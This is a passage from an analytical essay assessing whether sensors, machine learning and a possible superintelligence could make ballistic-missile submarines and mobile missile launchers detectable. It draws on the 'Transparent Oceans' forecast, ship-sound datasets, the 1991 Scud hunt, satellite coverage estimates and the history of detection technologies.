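The noise also has to be independent from sensor to sensor. If the noise in every pair of sensors has a correlation of 0.2, nine signatures of strength 2 reveal the submarine on 29% of looks instead of 96%. Adding more signatures of the same strength could never raise that above 58%. Some correlation is likely at sea, because the same wind makes underwater noise, roughens the surface that radar scans and moves salt water, which generates magnetic fields.

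Real objects other than SSBNs cause a different problem. A merchant ship has a steel hull, an engine and a wake, so several kinds of sensor can all detect it. The finder can rule out many merchant ships because they broadcast their positions, but attack submarines do not.

### The Australian forecast for the 2050s

*Transparent Oceans?* (2020), by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues at the Australian National University, is the main statement of the accumulation argument. It examines whether science and technology will make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, a decade they chose because the next generation of SSBNs will be in service by then. By "transparent" they meant that sensors could detect large, unusual objects in the water, such as submarines. Detection is only the first step in the finder's chain, and the study does not estimate whether anyone could track or strike what the sensors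 detected.

The group imagined a dense mesh of sensors on satellites, aircraft, ships, underwater vehicles and the seabed. The mesh would record sound, magnetism, gravity, wakes, heat, light, radiation, and chemical and biological traces. Computers would compare the readings with a detailed model of the ocean and pick out those that did not fit. Some of the sensors would depend on "new science", so the forecast also assumes some discovery.

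To turn this picture into a probability, the group held a two-day workshop in May 2019 and worked with Intelfuze, a program that intelligence analysts use to combine uncertain judgements. It uses subjective logic, a form of probability that also records how uncertain each probability is. The group followed four steps.

1. It chose ten developments that would affect the answer, such as better batteries, underwater communications and ways for submarines to avoid detection. It gave success in each a starting probability of 50%, saying it had no prior information, and did the same for transparency itself.
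2. It judged how strongly each development would influence others. If a state could integrate the whole mesh, for example, transparent oceans would be 90% likely.
3. It added evidence from 16 publications, rating the reliability of each and what it implied about the developments.
4. The software combined all of this into a probability and a separate figure for certainty.

| Assumption | Chance that the oceans become transparent | Certainty |
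|---|---|---|
| All ten developments included | 80% | 79% |
| The finder has no advantage from geography | 71% | 70% |
| Submarines gain nothing from better counter-detection | 88% | 77% |
| Neither geography nor counter-detection matters | 83% | 65% |

Counter-detection means anything that makes a submarine harder to find. Bradbury and colleagues accept that Western navies made their submarines orders of magnitude less detectable during the Cold War. But in their model, further progress in counter-detection lowers the chance of transparent oceans only from 88% to 80%. They conclude that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable".

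This conclusion depends a lot on the weights they chose. They judged that successful counter-detection would make it 75% likely that the oceans stay opaque. On the other side, they gave integration of the mesh and knowledge of ocean geography an influence of 90% each. The software then calculated that counter-detection would make only a modest difference.

The group's evidence also favours the finder. From the publications it used, the group drew 26 opinions about the nine developments that would help the finder, rating success 90% likely in 23 of them and 65% likely in the other three. A single report, by the American defence analyst Bryan Clark, supplied evidence on eight of the ten developments and was the only source on batteries. Based on a paper about identifying sharks from the DNA they leave in the water, the group rated it 90% likely that sensors based on new science will detect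 the quietest submarines, which is a very large step. It rated the same development 65% likely based on two papers on reactor antineutrinos, although a submarine's reactor produces far too few detectable events for a practical search.

The mesh also needs good sensors, vehicles, communications, batteries, ocean models and integration, so these developments are more like links in a chain than separate reasons for optimism. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance that all six succeeded would be only 53%. Advances in computing would help several at once, so the combined chance should be higher than that, but the published judgements do not show how the group allowed for the possibility that one would fail.

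Although its subtitle describes it as a "first principles analysis", the study does not calculate the strength of any signature, the range of any sensor or the number of sensors the mesh would need. It also describes the ocean as "homogeneous and static" relative to a submarine. Internal waves, swell and swarms of animals make that a poor description of the background in which a sensor has to detect a faint trail.

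Williams (2020), a member of the group, called the model "inherently subjective" in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* and said that new evidence might change its conclusions. In 2023, some members restated the forecast in The Conversation's *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, describing the model as "a series of educated guesses". They also called the forecast's certainty high, above 70%, although the study gave figures from 65% to 79% and labelled the two lowest "somewhat uncertain".

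The 80% is best read as the opinion of nine well-informed people from several fields. Their opinion has some value, but the software adds no new information about the sea. Before the workshop, the study's lead author had already judged in *New Submarines or Billion Dollar Coffins?* (Bradbury, 2017) that technology was more likely than not to make the oceans effectively transparent within 20 years.

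### Clark's forecast of 2015

The Australian model relies heavily on a report by Clark, a former submariner who had advised the head of the US Navy. In *The Emerging Era in Undersea Warfare*, Clark argued that scientists had known the physics behind most alternatives to passive sonar for decades, but that computers had been too slow to use it. Detecting a quiet submarine from small changes in its surroundings requires a detailed model of what the sea would look like without it. By January 2015, Clark thought that computers could run such models in real time and that "dramatic breakthroughs" were imminent.

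He listed several methods that might benefit:

- low-frequency active sonar, which sends out sound below 1,000 hertz that travels far but gives a blurred position
- listening for places where a submarine reflects or blocks the sea's natural noise
- looking for wakes and small changes at the surface
- detecting radiation or chemicals from the boat
- lasers and light-emitting diodes tuned to the colours that water absorbs least.

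More than eleven years later, there is no public evidence of a breakthrough against SSBNs in the open ocean. Ten years after Clark's report, Stefanick still judged that hunting American SSBNs would take enormous military spending, with a highly uncertain outcome. Tuned light still fades too quickly in water for searching an ocean, and nobody has shown publicly that wakes reveal a deep, slow submarine.

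Clark's forecast has done better in some respects. He expected the danger to grow most near defended coasts, and said that submarines would remain useful if they kept their distance and sent drones ahead. Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2015) quotes him as saying that the advantage of stealth would "continue to diminish", which is a much weaker claim than that the oceans would become transparent. China is now building the kind of network he had in mind. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe plans for five layers of sensors from the seabed to space. They cite Chinese state media for the aim of leaving deep-diving submarines with nowhere to hide, but that stated aim comes with no detection ranges or rates.

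Clark's explanation for the long wait now looks weaker. Computing has become vastly cheaper, and Fetter and Sankaran note that a phone released in 2023 was as fast as the world's best supercomputer of 2001. If slow processors had been the main obstacle, at least one of the methods on Clark's list should by now have shown clear public progress against a deep, slow submarine. A more likely obstacle is the lack of detailed measurements of the sea, without which even a fast computer cannot separate a submarine's trace from natural changes. Clark could still reply that navies keep their successes secret, or that the software needed to use the computing power has only recently matured.

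### Naming ships from their noise

That software is machine learning, which finds patterns in examples instead of following rules written by people. Open research on using it to detect submarines mostly concerns the sound of surface ships. Researchers cut recordings into short clips, label each with the type of ship, train the software on some of them, and test whether it can label the rest.

Collections of ship recordings have grown much larger. ShipsEar (2016), recorded near the Spanish port of Vigo, contains about three hours of sound. DeepShip (2021), recorded off western Canada, has 47 hours of noise from 265 cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) contains 4,521 hours from six Canadian listening stations, about 1,600 times as much as ShipsEar, with the sound matched to the identity signals that ships broadcast by radio.

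Identifying ships by sound is still not easy, even with more data. Cao and colleagues trained a network on unlabelled sound from ONCship and from a general collection of everyday noises, then built a simple classifier on what the network had learned. The classifier correctly identified the four ship types in DeepShip 62.45% of the time, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

They also tested whether software could recognise an individual ship from recordings made on other occasions. Its first guess was right more than 53% of the time, and the correct ship was among its top five guesses nearly 69% of the time. Recognising a particular submarine would help a navy track it by linking detections made days apart. But the software could only recognise ships it already had recordings of.

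Some published scores are much higher, but Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* why they can mislead. Their small neural network labelled 99.1% of ShipsEar clips correctly, but the standard version of that collection does not record which clips came from the same recording. If clips from the same recording end up in both the training set and the test set, the software can score well by recognising that recording's particular ship and background noise rather than the type of ship.

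On DeepShip, they put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set. Their best F1 score, averaged over the four ship types, was 0.72. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the software misses ships of a type and when it mislabels others as that type. They also tried to reproduce another team's published accuracy of 95.13% on DeepShip and got 62.13%, although their copy of the network had learned its training clips almost perfectly. They could not identify a single cause for the gap because the original publication left out several details.

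Soti and colleagues also compared their neural network with older statistical classifiers, which need far less computing. They used four standard ways of describing the frequencies in a recording.

| Description of the sound | Best older classifier (F1) | Small neural network (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies spaced roughly as people hear them | 0.683 | 0.723 |
| Frequencies spaced evenly | 0.687 | 0.713 |
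| Compressed summary of the spectrum | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Frequencies spaced like musical notes | 0.703 | 0.690 |

The neural network gained at most 0.04 and did slightly worse in one case. A network with about 71 times as many parameters (the numbers a network learns) did worse than the small one on the data used to choose between models. This suggests that the shortage of varied recordings limits performance more than model size. It is weak evidence about a superintelligence, though, because even the larger network was tiny by modern AI standards and learned from only 47 hours of sound.

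One result directly supports the accumulation argument. When Soti and colleagues combined one older classifier's predictions for all the five-second clips in a recording of a ship, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.70, but it still made many errors.

### Cleaning the signal

The usual way to train a network to recover a faint sound from a noisy recording is to mix noise into clean recordings of the sound and have the network remove the noise. *Passive Acoustic Monitoring of Noisy Coral Reefs* (2025) used this method to hear fish near Singapore, mixing fish calls with 569 snippets of ship noise from DeepShip and 218 of noise from currents. A navy would want a network that keeps the submarine's sound and removes everything else, and to train it this way, the navy would need clean recordings of the submarine.

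*Passive Underwater Acoustic Signal Separation based on Feature Decoupling Dual-path Network* (Liu and Jiang, 2025) addresses how to separate the sounds of different ships. Most networks for this task come from research on separating human voices, but Liu and Jiang report better results on the ShipsEar and DeepShip datasets with a network designed for underwater sound. In *AquaSignal* (2025), a noise-reduction program produced much clearer images of the sound, but the classifier that followed still made a notable number of errors on passenger ships and tankers.

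Software can make an image clearer, but it can't add information about the submarine that the recording lacks. A network can fill the gaps with guesses based on its training examples. If engineers know the exact shape of a signal and the noise is purely random, a standard filter already does as well as any software can. Better software helps when the noise has patterns it can learn, as the noise of merchant ships and whales does, or when nobody knows exactly what the signal looks like. Both conditions are common at sea, so some gain is plausible. Sanchez, too, expected only a gradual gain from AI in passive sonar.

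Even software that let a sonar work with a signal ten times weaker would only make up for about a decade of growth in the Barents Sea's shipping noise. The classification scores above cannot show whether software has achieved anything like this, because they measure how often it classifies ships correctly, not how faint a ship it can detect.

### MAGNETO

The US Navy has also paid for machine learning on magnetic data. Charles River Analytics, a small American research company, won a contract of nearly $1 million to develop a system called MAGNETO, which looks for submarines in readings from a flying magnetometer. The contract was due to end on 30 April 2026.

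MAGNETO first removes noise and extracts the most useful features of the signal. One classifier then detects whether a submarine is present, another identifies its type, and a third estimates its depth, speed and length. Todd Jennings, who leads the project, told SIGNAL Media in *A Submarine Attraction* that each stage gives more detail than the one before but is less reliable. The main difficulty is noise from the aircraft, solar weather, waves, undersea cables, sunken containers and other ships.

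Jennings said the system could find submarines where traditional processing would fail. But at the time of the interview, the team was testing it on submarines simulated with commercial physics software. The team had bought a magnetometer for a drone but had not yet recorded data over open water. The company has published no detection rate, false alarm rate or range, and a Navy spokesperson said only that the service was evaluating the technology.

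In another request, in HigherGov's *Magnetometer Classification of Underwater Objects*, the Navy wants this kind of software to determine a submarine's course, speed, depth, length, the position of its sail (the tower on top of the hull) and the number of blades on its propeller. The Navy specifies a sensor with noise below 0.35 picotesla in a one-hertz band, about 30 times less than the noise left after processing in the airborne test that Coy cites. With such a sensor, the natural background would be the main limit, and the software would have to deal with it.

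By the cube law, software that halved the remaining noise would extend the range by only about 26%. The Navy is still buying equipment for this short-range work. In February 2026 it ordered new magnetic sensors for its anti-submarine helicopters, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy orders 24 digital magnetic anomaly detection (DMAD) kits* (2026).

The Navy has also sought combined sensing for a small drone that an aircraft can drop. In Navy SBIR's *Expendable Sonobuoy-Launched Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, it requested software that can merge data from different kinds of sensor. It also asked developers to compare machine learning with other methods, so it was not assuming that machine learning would perform best.

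### From merchant ships to a quiet SSBN

Unlike an SSBN on patrol, the ships in the open results are on the surface, often close to the microphone, and make no attempt to be quiet. Cao and colleagues' close-range recordings are of ships within two kilometres. A patrolling SSBN may be too quiet to stand out from the background, and software that can tell a tug from a tanker has not been shown to detect such a boat.

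Training examples are scarce too. Open datasets get their labels from the signals that ships broadcast, and a submerged SSBN broadcasts nothing. Even among ordinary ships, some types are so much rarer than others that *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) introduces a special training method to compensate. An enemy SSBN is an extreme case. A navy can record its own boats at known positions, but a foreign boat has different machinery and propellers, and its owner will try to prevent anyone from recording it.

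The sea also changes the sound on its way to the microphone. According to *UA-Bench* (2026), real recordings combine the source and the effects of its path, and researchers cannot vary one while holding the other fixed. A classifier may therefore learn features of a particular place or season along with those of the ship. Soti and colleagues found that performance can drop sharply on new recordings even when the ship types stay the same.

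Proving that a detector rarely raises false alarms would take a great deal of data. In the example of 100,000 cells, the finder wanted at most one false contact per look. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector meets that limit would take about 300,000 independent examples of empty sea with no false alarms. The whole ONCship dataset has about 271,000 minutes of sound, many of them with ships present, and neighbouring minutes are not independent.

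Simulation could ease the shortage. Researchers can calculate how a given sound would reach a microphone at different depths and distances, and MAGNETO's developers have simulated whole submarines. A superintelligence might build much more accurate models of hulls and seas and use them to train a detector on millions of simulated encounters. It could also learn from unlabelled recordings what the sea normally sounds like and flag anything unusual. But many unusual sounds in the sea have nothing to do with submarines, and the detector's owner would still have to test it on real boats to know whether the simulations were accurate.

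Navies may already have done better than the open literature suggests. Clark describes how the US Navy trailed Soviet nuclear submarines for much of the Cold War, so it probably holds recordings that no public dataset contains. The Navy also spends far more than the MAGNETO contract alone would suggest. In September 2025 it awarded Metron $49.4 million to develop sonar processing with AI, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Navy picks Metron for advanced research in sonar signal processing* (2025). The results of such work are usually secret whether it succeeds or fails, so the lack of a public breakthrough is only modest evidence that none has happened.

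## Mobile missile launchers and the 1991 Scud hunt

The accumulation argument starts out stronger on land, because light and radar pass through air with little loss. Some commercial radar satellites can show details a quarter of a metre across, so a 12-metre launcher on an open road would span nearly 50 points of the image. No submarine at patrol depth is that visible. To avoid detection, launcher crews rely on cover, movement and the many other heavy vehicles that look like theirs.

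### What gives a launcher away

A launcher has many signatures, and existing sensors can detect all of them in the right conditions.

| Signature | What can detect it | What hides or confuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Cameras, imaging radar | Netting, tunnels, bridges, bodywork like an ordinary lorry's |
| Metal | Radar | Metal mesh, radar-absorbing material, other lorries |
| Heat | Infrared cameras | A cold engine, warm ground, other engines |
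| Movement | Radar that detects moving objects | Stopping, or driving across the radar's line of sight |
| Ground vibration | Sensors near the road | Distance, other heavy traffic |
| Tracks | Cameras, or radar images from before and after | Paved roads, rain, wind, other vehicles |
| Radio | Satellites or aircraft that triangulate the transmitter | Landlines, couriers, very short transmissions |
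| Support convoy | Cameras, radar | Disguised vehicles, wide spacing |
| Launch plume | Infrared satellites, pilots, soldiers | Almost nothing |

A missile's launch plume is its brightest signature and the hardest to hide, but it is useless for a disarming strike because the missile has already launched.

Ordinary lorries share most of a mobile launcher's other features. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 1980s Soviet programme to put an intercontinental missile and its launcher in a vehicle that looked from outside like a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. They say that it would have been indistinguishable, even in the sharpest satellite images, from the hundreds of thousands of other such lorries on Soviet highways.

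### Hunting Scuds in Iraq

In January 1991, a US-led coalition began an air campaign to drive the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. Iraq responded by firing Scuds at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. These were Soviet-designed ballistic missiles that Iraqi engineers had modified to fly farther. General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition's American commander, had called the inaccurate missiles "militarily insignificant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. But coalition leaders feared that the attacks would draw Israel into the war and that their Arab allies would then leave the coalition.

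Conditions favoured the Coalition's search. Its aircraft controlled the sky over Iraq, much of the launch area was open desert, and the hunt lasted about six weeks.

The Iraqis never used their fixed launchers, although planners had expected them to fire from these first and knew of 28 in western Iraq. Planners were also wrong to expect mobile crews to follow Soviet practice, in which setting up and firing a missile could take 90 minutes. The Iraqis had probably sent most of their mobile launchers into hiding by the end of August 1990. Analysts noticed vehicles disappearing from the bases a few at a time but could not find out where they had gone.

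*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, describes how the Iraqi crews tried to avoid detection. They cut launch preparation to less than half an hour and avoided sending signals that could reveal a missile before launch. They hid launchers in gullies, in culverts, under highway bridges and in prepared pens beside the roads. Some supply vehicles looked like civilian buses. The crews also set out decoys. UN observers later could not tell the best of these from real launchers at more than 25 yards.

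The table summarises the hunt.

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Scuds fired | about 88 |
| Mobile launchers Iraq had | mid-thirties by the American estimate, 19 by Iraq's later declaration |
| Sorties against Scud targets, by the widest count | 2,493 |
| Strikes on missile targets of all kinds | about 1,460 |
| Strikes reported against mobile launchers | about 215 |
| Scud launches that patrolling aircrews saw | 42 |
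| Occasions when those crews then released weapons | 8 |
| Mobile launchers that aircrews claimed to have destroyed | about 80 |
| Confirmed kills by aircraft | 0 |

The figure of 2,493 sorties comes from Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. It is much higher than the 1,460 strikes mainly because about 1,000 patrols found no launcher and bombed something else. Nearly half of the strikes hit fixed sites, or culverts and bridges where a launcher might have been hiding. About another 30% hit factories and other parts of the missile programme. The US Department of Defense later counted 42 Scuds that landed in or near Israel and 46 that struck the Kuwait theatre.

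Special forces claimed another nine to eleven launchers, bringing the total claimed to about 90, more than twice the highest estimate of how many Iraq had. At least 60% of the claims were therefore false. Most of the objects the coalition hit were probably decoys, tanker lorries or other things that looked like launchers on a sensor. Officials showed reporters a film of one such attack as proof of success, but the vehicles in it were probably fuel lorries.

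Time reported that American commanders had claimed to have destroyed 16 mobile launchers during the war, and that the Pentagon later conceded the damage was less than it had thought. UN inspectors destroyed ten of the 19 launchers that Iraq declared and confirmed that the Iraqis had destroyed the other nine. The official survey of the air war, which the RAND study quotes, found "no indisputable proof" that fixed-wing aircraft had destroyed any launchers. Aircraft may still have hit a few, because nobody knows exactly how many launchers Iraq started with.

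### Why seeing a launch was not enough

Crews could rarely find a launcher before it fired, so they circled near the launch areas, hoping to attack it just afterwards. On the 42 occasions, aircrews saw the missile taking off, though RAND's account treats these as sightings of launchers. More than 80% of launches were at night, and a British soldier recalled that the fireball was visible from 30 miles away across flat desert.

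The flash showed where the launcher had been. Its crew could drive away within minutes, and the aircraft's radar and infrared sensors could not reliably tell it from other lorries or from the desert background. In trials late in 1990, the US Air Force had given aircrews the exact coordinates of a real Scud launcher and sent them to look for it at night. They still found it almost impossible to pick out, especially when the missile was lying flat.

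Knowing the launch point to within a square mile was generally not enough to find the launcher, though a Pentagon advisory panel thought an experienced crew had a fairly good chance if it knew the launcher's position to within a kilometre or two. But a launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in two minutes. After ten minutes, if it can drive in any direction, it could be anywhere within 314 square kilometres.

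American and British special forces also searched on the ground in western Iraq, an area of about 75,000 square kilometres. When a British team found a target, at least 50 minutes passed before aircraft bombed it. Some teams grew frustrated with the delay and attacked launchers themselves with shoulder-fired missiles. After the first week, Iraq fired at Israel from the west, where special forces were searching, about as often as it fired at Arab states from the south, where they were not.

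The hunt may have hampered the Iraqis. They fired 33 missiles in the first seven days (4.7 a day) and 55 in the remaining 36 (1.5 a day), although the rate rose again in the later weeks. Such disruption is useful in a conventional war, but a disarming strike has to stop nearly every launcher from firing at all.

American forces had faced a similar problem in Laos in the 1960s, when they tried to stop the lorries supplying North Vietnam's troops in South Vietnam. The RAND study cites an estimate that 15 lorries a day were enough to supply those troops. The United States flew up to 450 sorties a day against the route, but some lorries always got through. Likewise, a nuclear state may need only a few surviving launchers to retaliate.

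*Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets* (Vick, Moore and colleagues, 2002), a summary of RAND research for the US Air Force, found that enemies were responding to American air power by hiding in civilian traffic, towns and woods. This had worked in the Gulf and Kosovo, particularly for long-range mobile missiles.

The Scud hunt is an imperfect guide to a nuclear attack. An attacker's task would be easier in one way, because a pilot would not need to pick out the vehicle. A 100-kiloton warhead could wreck an unprotected launcher about three kilometres away, so one warhead would easily cover the square mile that was too large for the aircrews to search. But the task would be harder in another way. Iraqi crews revealed their positions by firing and then had to survive to fire again, while the crew of an intercontinental missile can stay hidden until its only launch, after which destroying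 the vehicle achieves nothing.

### Satellites that could keep watch

Imaging satellites have become cheaper and more capable since 1991. The French SPOT satellites launched between 1986 and 1993 cost $200 million each to build, and two of them together could photograph a given place once a day, showing details 10 metres across. Fetter and Sankaran report that the American company Planet now operates 21 satellites that cost less than $5 million each, show details half a metre across and pass over a place about six times a day. Planet intends to raise this to as many as 30 passes a day.

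Cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, though, and over land they have both for only about 30% of all hours on average. An attacker who has to see every weapon at once therefore cannot rely on them. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have seen all four at once for less than 1% of the year.

Radar works at night and through cloud. Synthetic aperture radar can image a parked launcher, and moving-target radar can follow one on the road, because an echo from a moving object comes back at a slightly different frequency. Following a moving launcher from orbit is hard because the satellite itself moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, and a lorry at 60 kilometres an hour travels at only about 0.2% of that speed. Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite still detected cars moving at 8 kilometres an hour. Together,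 the two kinds of radar could follow a launcher as it drove, stopped and drove again, unless it went into a tunnel.

In 2007, the US Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking mobile launchers. According to Fetter and Sankaran, it would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build, and about as much again to run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area 20–40% of the time, with an average wait of seven minutes for a satellite. Under the most optimistic assumptions, it could have observed fairly fast vehicles 40–67% of the time. Imaging an area 75% of the time at one-metre resolution would have taken 88 satellites, with each extra one costing about $1 billion.

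The Finnish company ICEYE now builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each. They are about 100 times cheaper than the large ones in the 2007 study, but each covers about 100 times less ground, so matching the 21 large satellites would take about 2,100 small ones and cost $10–21 billion. The saving is much smaller than the price of a single satellite suggests, and small satellites typically last only a few years. Their small antennas are also worse at detecting slow vehicles.

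Launching 2,100 satellites is no longer implausible. SpaceX had more than 5,800 communications satellites in orbit by April 2024, and launching 2,100 satellites the size of ICEYE's would cost about $270 million at current prices. If AI cut the price of the satellites themselves by orders of magnitude, as Pimpale thinks it could, a rich state could afford far better coverage than planners imagined in 2007. That would support the accumulation argument without any new discovery.

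### How far a lost launcher can go

A gap in coverage matters because the launcher can use it to move. If the attacker last saw the launcher t minutes before the warhead lands and the crew can drive at speed v in any direction, the launcher could be anywhere in an area of

A = π(vt)²

If each warhead wrecks any launcher within a distance r, the attacker needs at least (vt/r)² warheads to cover that area. If the launcher can drive only along a single road, the attacker needs vt/r. The table assumes that v is 60 kilometres an hour, that r is three kilometres, and that the crew starts driving as soon as the attacker loses sight of the launcher.

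| Situation | Time since last seen | Area | Warheads, single road | Warheads, any direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view until launch, missile fired from nearby | 10 minutes | 310 km² | 4 | 12 |
| In view until launch, missile fired from another continent | 30 minutes | 2,800 km² | 10 | 100 |
| As above, after the 7-minute wait in the 2007 study | 37 minutes | 4,300 km² | 13 | 153 |
| As above, after a 48-minute gap between 30 evenly spaced passes a day | 78 minutes | 19,100 km² | 26 | 676 |

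Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate that an attacker would need several to a dozen warheads for each launcher on a single road. If launchers could use several roads or leave the road, the attacker would need at least several dozen for each.

Suppose a country had 100 launchers, each confined to a single road. Even with perfect satellite coverage, an attack from another continent would take 1,000 warheads. The 14 American SSBNs together carry about 1,100 to 1,400. Better satellites alone can't solve this problem, because the launchers keep moving while the attacking missiles are in flight.

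One way the attacker can shorten that time is to fire from closer. Pimpale says missiles from submarines near the coast, or weapons dropped from orbit, could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, though Fetter and Sankaran give 20 to 40 minutes for long-range ballistic missiles, including those fired from submarines. A shorter flight leaves the defender less time to warn its crews. If the flight took ten minutes and the warning took four to reach a parked launcher, the crew could drive for only six minutes, and two warheads would cover the distance it could travel on a single road.

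The other way is to update the target's position during the flight. If a warhead received a fresh position one minute before landing and could steer towards it, one warhead would be enough. American engineers developed warheads that could steer during re-entry in the 1970s, and the US Army deployed one on a shorter-range missile in the mid-1980s. But the United States has chosen not to let its nuclear missiles receive information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the signal or divert the warhead. A superintelligence might help to improve that link, but this is an engineering and security problem that does not involve a new signature.

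### Picking launchers out of the traffic

Even a short gap in tracking creates a second problem, because the finder has to recognise the launcher when it reappears. Suppose there is one similar lorry for every 10 square kilometres. The area the launcher could have reached contains about one such lorry after a two-minute gap, about 15 after seven minutes, and about 720 after 48 minutes. Roads limit where the launcher can go, which might lower these numbers, but other lorries use the same roads.

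Automated image analysis could help by checking far more images than people can, but it would face the same false-alarm problem as the search for submarines. In a country with 100 launchers and 200,000 heavy lorries, software that recognised every launcher and wrongly flagged only 1% of the lorries would produce 2,000 false contacts, so any one contact would have about a 5% chance of being real. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 33%, but the attacker would still have to hit about three targets for each real launcher.

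Software could do better by following launchers instead of trying to recognise them. A satellite system that continuously watched garrison gates and the surrounding area could track each launcher from the moment it left, even if it looked exactly like a lorry. It would still lose track of launchers that entered tunnels or crowded depots. Before the 1991 war, analysts knew that Scud vehicles were leaving their bases but could not watch them continuously to see where they went.

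Pimpale thinks satellites and AI-driven image analysis could locate most launchers after they disperse, at least until defenders built tunnels and decoys. Fetter and Sankaran are more sceptical that software could recognise the launchers. They point out that a state may not practise all its methods of concealment in peacetime, so an attacker could not be confident that its software would work in a war. Training examples are still easier to get for launchers than for submarines, since satellites can photograph launchers in exercises and parades. A superintelligence could also simulate disguises it had never seen, but the attacker could not check those simulations against the disguises the other side was keeping for a war.

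Satellites might threaten mobile launchers most before the launchers leave their garrisons. Fetter and Sankaran warn that an attacker who saw a state preparing to disperse its forces might strike first, while the launchers were still at known locations. The attacker would have to notice the preparations and act in time, but would not have to track launchers on the road.

### What a new signature would add

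On land, the most useful new signature would distinguish a launcher from an ordinary lorry and pass through camouflage. Neutron emission, a known signature, comes close to doing both. A warhead containing four kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium emits roughly 250,000 neutrons a second, which no ordinary cargo does.

Distance makes neutron detection useless for a wide search. At 100 metres, about two of the warhead's neutrons cross each square metre every second, while cosmic rays produce a background of about 100. A detector beside the road could pick out the warhead if the vehicle stayed nearby for several minutes. Even with no air in the way, each square metre of a detector on a satellite 500 kilometres up would receive about one of the warhead's neutrons every five months. The atmosphere would absorb nearly all of those, because it has as much mass above each square metre as ten metres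 of water. A better detector could not change this, because it can only count the neutrons that reach it.

Some trace that nobody has noticed might be detectable from farther away. To distinguish a launcher from other heavy vehicles, it would probably have to come from the missile or warhead, because the chassis, engine and tyres are similar. It would also have to get through whatever covered the launcher. Physicists know well what warheads and rocket fuel give off, so an undiscovered trace is less likely here than in the complicated water flow behind a submarine. Even so, a search of known physics cannot rule out a subtle chemical or electrical difference that nobody has tried to measure.

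A distinctive signature would let a finder tell launchers from lorries and decoys, but it would not provide enough sensors to watch every road or stop launchers from moving while the attacker's missiles were in flight. In 1991, the lack of such a signature was a large part of the difficulty, since crews with exact coordinates could not pick out a launcher. With today's satellites, a finder could get around much of that difficulty by watching continuously. I therefore think the main obstacles on land are coverage, clutter and time, more than the lack of a new signature. More satellites, better tracking and steerable warheads could reduce all three without a scientific discovery.

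## How often established physics has yielded a decisive new way to detect

Nobody can calculate the range of a sensor that relies on an effect nobody has thought of. But we can use history as a rougher guide by counting how often armed forces have gained a decisive new way to detect things, and checking whether each one came from new or established physics.

The table lists seven methods that worked, starting in 1915, when the French physicist Paul Langevin began the research that led to active sonar. A method counts as decisive if it let its owner find most of the targets it was meant for, at long range, for years. The dates for when the physics was known involve some judgement, since a principle can be known long before anyone connects it with detection.

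| Method | Physics known | First military use | Kind of discovery | Decisive, and for how long? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active sonar | 1880, crystals that turn electricity into vibration | about 1920 | Unexploited effect | No, too short-ranged |
| Radar | 1888, metal reflects radio waves | 1938 | Unexploited effect | Yes, against aircraft since 1940, though stealth has eroded it since the 1980s |
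| Magnetic anomaly detection | 1833, first magnetometer | about 1942 | New instrument | No, except in narrow straits |
| Infrared sensing | 1800, heat rays beyond red light | 1945 | Unexploited effect | Yes, for missile launches since about 1970 |
| Listening for low-frequency tones in the deep sea | 1919, theory of how the sea bends sound | 1952 | Unexploited effect | Yes, for about 25 years |
| Photography from satellites | 1839, photography | 1960 | New instrument | Yes, for silos and bases, to this day |
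| Over-the-horizon radar | 1924, proof that the upper atmosphere reflects radio | late 1960s | Unexploited effect | No |

Across the seven detection methods, the median gap between the physics and its first military use is 50 years. None needed a new law of physics when it went into service.

### How the successes came about

British work on radar began early in 1935, when the Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft should reflect enough of a radio signal for a receiver on the ground to detect it. Wilkins also remembered Post Office engineers complaining that passing aircraft disturbed their reception. On 26 February a test with an existing BBC transmitter detected a bomber about 13 kilometres away. By September 1939 about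 20 radar stations were operating along Britain's coast.

Radar is the best historical case for the discovery argument. Someone who knew the standard equations found a decisive method on paper, after others had noticed the effect as a nuisance in their equipment. But the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer had already patented a device for detecting ships by radio echoes in 1904. Navies showed little interest, and the transmitters and receivers of the time were not powerful or sensitive enough to make it useful at long range.

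The other most relevant decisive case is the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of American microphones on the seabed. It relied on a layer of the deep ocean that carries sound over long distances. Sound slows down as the water gets colder with depth, then speeds up as the pressure rises, so in much of the ocean it travels slowest about a kilometre down. Sound waves bend towards this slowest layer, which keeps them away from the surface and the seabed. In 1944 the American geophysicists Maurice Ewing and Joe Worzel set off small explosive charges at sea and recorded them more than 1,000 kilometres away.

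The US Navy combined this channel with a method called low-frequency analysis and recording, or LOFAR. A submarine's engines and pumps turn at steady speeds, so they give off steady tones. LOFAR splits the incoming sound into very narrow frequency bands and plots each band over time, which makes a tone stand out as a line. Narrowing the band from 100 hertz to 0.1 hertz cuts the noise 1,000-fold while keeping the whole tone.

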